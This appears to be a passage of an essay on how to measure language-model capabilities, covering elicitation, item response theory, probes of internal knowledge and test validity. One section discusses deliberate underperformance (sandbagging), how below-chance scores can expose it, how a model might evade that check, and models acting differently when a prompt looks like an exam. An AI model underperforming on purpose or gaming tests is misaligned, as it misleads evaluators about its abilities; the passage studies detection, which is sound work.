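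A tester could use this reasoning to excuse any failure. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without software tools. This reply deserves serious consideration because it can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, models should recover when they have a counting tool, and they should also fail at counting letters when no analogy is involved. If an explanation for a failure makes no such prediction, it gives no reason to think the model has the ability.

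### Would it succeed if it tried?

Defining ability as reliable success under some set of conditions is too generous, because the prompt might supply the answer. If a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be right every time without adding the numbers.

Philosophers have long analyzed the claim that a person can do something as meaning that they would do it if they tried. In the version for language models, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". "Tries" is only shorthand here. For example, a model counts as trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its output.

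A rough behavioral test for this is whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check. The test doesn't require correct answers, so a model that is trying to add can pass even if it gets the sum wrong.

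On this account, a tester should set aside the runs in which the model didn't attempt the task. Say a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds in 54 and fails in 6. Its success rate is 54 percent, but it succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts. A company that wants to know how often its customers will get a correct answer needs the first figure, while someone asking whether safety training removed an ability or only made the model less willing to use it needs the second. If the model had refused 98 times, the two remaining attempts would provide very little evidence of its ability. The 90 percent figure could also overstate its ability if the model refuses mainly when the task is hard.

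The account has some well-known problems. A person with a severe fear of heights might easily walk across a bridge if she tried, but be unable to bring herself to try, and it seems wrong to say that she can cross it. Similarly, if training made a model refuse every prompt for hate speech, the conditional might still be true of the model, although no user could ever get the output. The behavioral test has limits too. In translation, almost any change to the text is relevant, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. The test also can't distinguish between two strategies that give the same output for every input.

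Other philosophers object that language models can't try, because they aren't agents and don't do anything. I think this matters less for testing than it seems, because a tester only needs an explanation that predicts outputs, whether or not "trying" is the right word.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two further definitions. One ties a capability to a stated set of inputs, as in "this model adds correctly for all pairs of two-digit numbers", which repeated testing can support directly. Under the other, a model has a capability if part of its network computes the function, even if the model never uses that part, so it could have the capability and a success rate of zero. Millière and Rathkopf cite a real example from work on small networks trained to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face). A general method had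 already formed in these networks while memorized answers were still holding down the test score.

### How success changes with difficulty

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that a capability is the relationship between the demands of a task and the chance of success, rather than a success rate. They compare it to fragility, which an engineer measures by finding the force at which a glass breaks, not by averaging over a collection of knocks. To measure a capability, a tester has to guess which features make the task hard, measure those features separately from the model's results, and vary them.

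Here are two invented models that add pairs of numbers.

| Digits in each number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 56% |
| 4 | 90% | 52% |
| 6 | 10% | 48% |
| 8 | 2% | 44% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Model A adds well up to about four digits, and a tester could predict that it will fail at ten. Model B's results barely depend on length, so something else must be causing most of its errors. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) similarly reports that, on tasks that need several abilities at once, systems with similar overall scores can have very different levels of each ability.

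This approach is difficult to apply because nobody knows which features make most tasks hard for language models. The number of digits is an obvious candidate in arithmetic, but legal reasoning has no obvious equivalent. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it the central scientific challenge. Until someone solves it, their account is more useful for criticizing averages than for replacing them.

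### Why poor elicitation gives an underestimate

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and settings that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. If r(s) is the model's true success rate under a setup s, the best it can do is the maximum of r(s) over all allowed setups. The rate under any one setup can't exceed that maximum, so a test with a single prompt gives a lower bound on what the model could do, apart from sampling error. The allowed setups have to exclude prompts that give away the answer.

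The best settings depend on the task. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added an instruction to think step by step to the prompts of four models that already reason before answering. The instruction improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall of facts by about one point on two sets of trivia questions, so the model's default behavior slightly understated what it knew. The same instruction made three models less accurate on math problems. Letting a model reason can matter more than adding such an instruction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning raised pass@k on factual questions for every model and dataset tested, with larger gains for weaker models. This is a little surprising, since looking up a fact doesn't seem to require reasoning.

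Searching for the best prompt can lead a tester to overestimate a capability, just as searching for the worst wording can lead them to underestimate it. If a tester runs each of 20 prompts 50 times, and the true success rate is 0.6 for all of them, the highest observed rate will average about 0.73. Here too, the final figure should come from fresh runs.

Poor elicitation most weakens claims that a model can't do something. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that tests readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't. They evaluate the negative claim with a one-sided statistical test against a safety threshold. This handles sampling error correctly, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. But 3,000 failures with one prompt only put the success rate with that prompt below 0.1 percent. A determined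 user will try other prompts, and the tester has no such bound for those without sampling them too.

### A score presupposes a theory

Jo and Wilson argue that treating a score as evidence of a capability assumes some theory of what the capability is. They contrast language models with a program that detects a rare disease. Everyone agrees on what that program is for, so testers know to count missed cases and false alarms. A benchmark such as MMLU-Pro mixes factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show which of them improved.

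Average accuracy corresponds to the theory that every item is equally informative. Item response theory instead estimates an ability from which items the model got right. The version that Jo and Wilson describe adds a "discrimination" to the earlier formula for ability and difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = discrimination × ability − difficulty

A high-discrimination item sharply separates strong test-takers from weak ones, while almost anyone might get a low-discrimination item right or wrong. A test might have ten items with a difficulty of 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. If model A answers four of the high-discrimination items and one of the others correctly, and model B answers one of the high-discrimination items and four of the others correctly, both have a success rate of 50%. But the ability that best fits the results is 0.45 for model A and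 −0.45 for model B.

Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven small open-weight models on eight tasks, using the reworded questions described earlier. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way. Item response theory also separated some models that average accuracy could not, and it needed fewer questions because the most informative ones were selected as testing went on. The theories differed more in their estimates of how good a model was. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognizing sarcasm and at checking whether any of five words belonged to a category, but it got a lower ability score for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

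The other two theories describe a language model by its skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the tester lists the skills that each item needs. A test-taker who has them all answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and one who lacks at least one of them can only guess. If the chance of a slip is 0.1 and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.25, a question that needs both addition and subtraction has a success rate of 0.9 for someone with both skills and 0.25 for everyone else. Another version requires only one of the listed skills, for questions that can be solved in several ways. A Bayesian network skill model adds links between skills, so that evidence about one changes the estimate of another.

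These two theories gave clearly different estimates of social reasoning. In the diagnostic model, recommending movies was assumed to require social reasoning, so the language models' poor recommendations implied that their social reasoning was poor. Jo and Wilson's network also included world knowledge as a skill. Much of the failure could then be attributed to a lack of such knowledge, and the language models received markedly higher scores for social reasoning. Because both analyses used the same answers, a tester would need new items to decide between them, such as questions about social situations that require no outside knowledge.

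Voudouris and colleagues think that item response theory has the same basic fault as an average. It infers both ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers, so an item counts as hard because test-takers fail it, and nobody has to explain what makes it hard. I find this a convincing objection to calling the result a capability, but a less convincing one to using the method, which can still predict how a model will do on similar items if the difficulty estimates are good.

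Another reply to Jo and Wilson is that benchmarks are engineering tools. Developers need a quick number to judge whether a change helped, and they can accept some vagueness about what it measures as long as it tracks real performance. Jo and Wilson agree that this use is legitimate, but they argue that it still involves assumptions about which score differences matter and which are noise, and that stating those assumptions need not slow anyone down. They also point out that people reuse scores in settings far from the original one.

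I think the engineers are mostly right when a developer is comparing two versions of a product on the same questions. Average accuracy is enough for that, if the questions resemble the tasks the product is used for. But their defense covers only that use. A company that announces its new model is better at reasoning has made a claim about a skill, and it can't then say the benchmark was only a tool for internal comparisons.

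### Answers that a thousand runs never produce

A model might also know something that it almost never writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used about 1,700 questions with one short answer each, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them.

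Gekhman and colleagues then paired each correct answer on the list with each wrong one. They measured the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of writing the answer, or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, which they trained on other questions.

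One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The list had two correct answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" method in five, and the probe in all eight. In 1,000 runs, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key.

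On average, the probe's score was 40 percent higher than that of the best method based on outputs, with the gap ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. Excluding questions where the model had produced the answer in other words lowered this to 7.2 percent. These answers limit what repeated sampling can achieve. The model's greedy answers were correct 21.2 percent of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy to 23.7 percent, and it would have been 32.0 percent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

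Ranking an answer first on a list is easier than producing it, just as recognizing a name is easier than recalling it. Some of the 9 percent may also be luck. If the list has 20 wrong answers, random scoring puts the correct one first about once in 21 questions. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge over all the ways of asking a question, but they used only one wording of each to save computing, and the models answered without reasoning first. An answer that never appears in 1,000 runs of one wording might appear with another, or after some reasoning, as the results of *Thinking to Recall* suggest.

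*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers. The test supplies the first token of the correct answer and checks whether the model can finish it. To check that the cue isn't simply giving the answer away, the test also uses the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and about equally likely.

### Hidden, or only below a threshold?

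Some knowledge that seems hidden in a model is not very hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "YES" every time, and half of the conclusions did follow, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. But when a probe of the model's internal numbers was given one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, it scored the valid one higher 96 percent of the time.

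But nearly all of the same information was present in the output. When Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES", the difference was larger for the valid conclusion in 89 percent of such pairs. The scores were so skewed toward "YES" that the difference never fell below zero. Changing one number, the cutoff between the two answers, raised accuracy to 81 percent. Showing the model four solved examples had nearly the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

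In another test, on paths through a grid that were too long for the model to follow, neither the probe nor the output scores did much better than chance, so the method doesn't always find knowledge. Villuri and colleagues also warn that in the more usual setting, where a model writes free answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness as well as a probe did. This is a reason for caution about probes in general, but it doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues, who compared answers to the same question and included output scores among their baselines. All of this work used small models, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones.

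### Counting what hasn't come up yet

Ecologists can estimate how many species a survey missed. If many species turned up only once, many more probably didn't turn up at all. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this method to language models. They asked nine models to name 20 mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times each, and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites.

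Suppose a theorem comes up λ times on average in a survey of a certain size, and its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. The chance that it is missing from one survey but present in a second of the same size is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

The terms on the right are the chances of seeing it exactly once, twice, three times and so on, with alternating signs. Adding up over all theorems, the expected number of new ones in the second survey is

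n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …

where n₁ is the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. If 12 theorems came up once, 5 twice and 2 three times, and none more often, a second survey should find about 9 new ones. For a survey t times as large, each term is multiplied by a power of t and the sum becomes wildly unstable, so Li and colleagues used a version that gives less weight to the later terms.

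The estimates changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 had named 868 theorems and GPT-4o 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Li and colleagues say that models typically express 20 to 50 percent of what they know. Their theorem results don't fit that range well, since seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total.

Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the data, and it predicted the hidden part accurately for surveys up to three times as large as the visible part. Their published totals are for surveys a hundred times as large, which they could not check. The totals are also hard to believe as measures of knowledge, since the estimate is 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for Llama 3 3B, a far smaller and weaker model. The method seems to estimate how many theorems a model would eventually name in response to one particular prompt,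 and clearer instructions did raise the totals. It doesn't count theorems that a model has learned but would never name in response to that prompt. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it.

### Errors that more runs make precise

A systematic error shifts every run in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose a model has memorized 20 of a test's 100 items from its training data, and its success rate on new items of the same kind is 60 percent. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent. With enough runs, the confidence interval for those 100 items shrinks to almost nothing around 68 percent, which is 8 points above the model's success rate on new items.

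| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized items | Too high | Write new items of the same difficulty |
| Wrong answer key | Too low, unless the model makes the same mistake | Have experts solve the items that the model always misses |
| A misreading shared by all runs | Too low | Rewrite the ambiguous phrase |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Try other prompts, or train the model briefly on similar tasks |
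| Recognition of the test | Too high or too low | Present the items as ordinary requests |

Repeated runs can reveal suspicious items, as with the apples in GSM8K, but they can't show whether the model has memorized an item or can really solve it.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. A model might give wrong answers on purpose because its instructions or training favor a low score. On multiple-choice questions, a score well below chance can reveal this. A model that guesses among four options will get about 25 of 100 right, and the chance of 10 or fewer is well under one in a thousand, so a score of 10 suggests that the model can identify correct answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 25. The test for "trying" doesn't help much either. A model that always adds 1 to the correct sum changes its answer when the numbers change and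 keeps it when only the wording does, so it looks like an honest failure at addition until somebody notices the pattern.

Voudouris and colleagues treat this as a reason to measure separately how success depends on the difficulty of the task and how behavior depends on incentives, such as signs that someone is watching. If a model's score falls when the prompt suggests that a high score will have unwelcome consequences, the difficulty hasn't changed, so the drop can't be due to a lack of ability. A model may also be more careful when a prompt looks like an exam, and an agent with web access may search for the answers, which is why Rabanser and colleagues blocked copies of GAIA. Rewording an item won't remove these effects if every version still looks like an exam question.

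### Consistent but not valid

Even a perfectly consistent test is valid only if it measures what the tester says it measures. The tiny model answered "YES" to 1,200 logic questions, and changing the order of the answer options made no difference. Its score of 50 percent reflected its preference for that word, and would have been the same whether it had no grasp of logic or had a good grasp but a badly placed cutoff for answering "YES".

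Classical test theory makes the relationship precise. The correlation between a test and any outcome that it should predict can be no higher than

√(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

as long as the errors in the two are unrelated. Take a questionnaire meant to measure how honest models are, and compare its scores with how often the same models make false statements in realistic tasks. If both measures have a reliability of 0.81, the correlation can't be stronger than 0.81. Running the questionnaire many more times might raise its reliability to nearly 1, and the limit would rise to 0.9. The actual correlation could still be zero, because models may have learned what an honest answer to a questionnaire looks like without being any less likely to make things up.

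To establish validity, a tester needs evidence from outside the test. Scores should agree with other measures of the same skill, and agree less with measures of different skills. They should also predict how the model does in the setting people care about. For the algebra problem at the start of this section, the tester would need new problems with different numbers, problems that require the same algebra in an unfamiliar setting, and problems that look similar but require only arithmetic. A model that does well on the last group and badly on the others is succeeding at something other than algebra.
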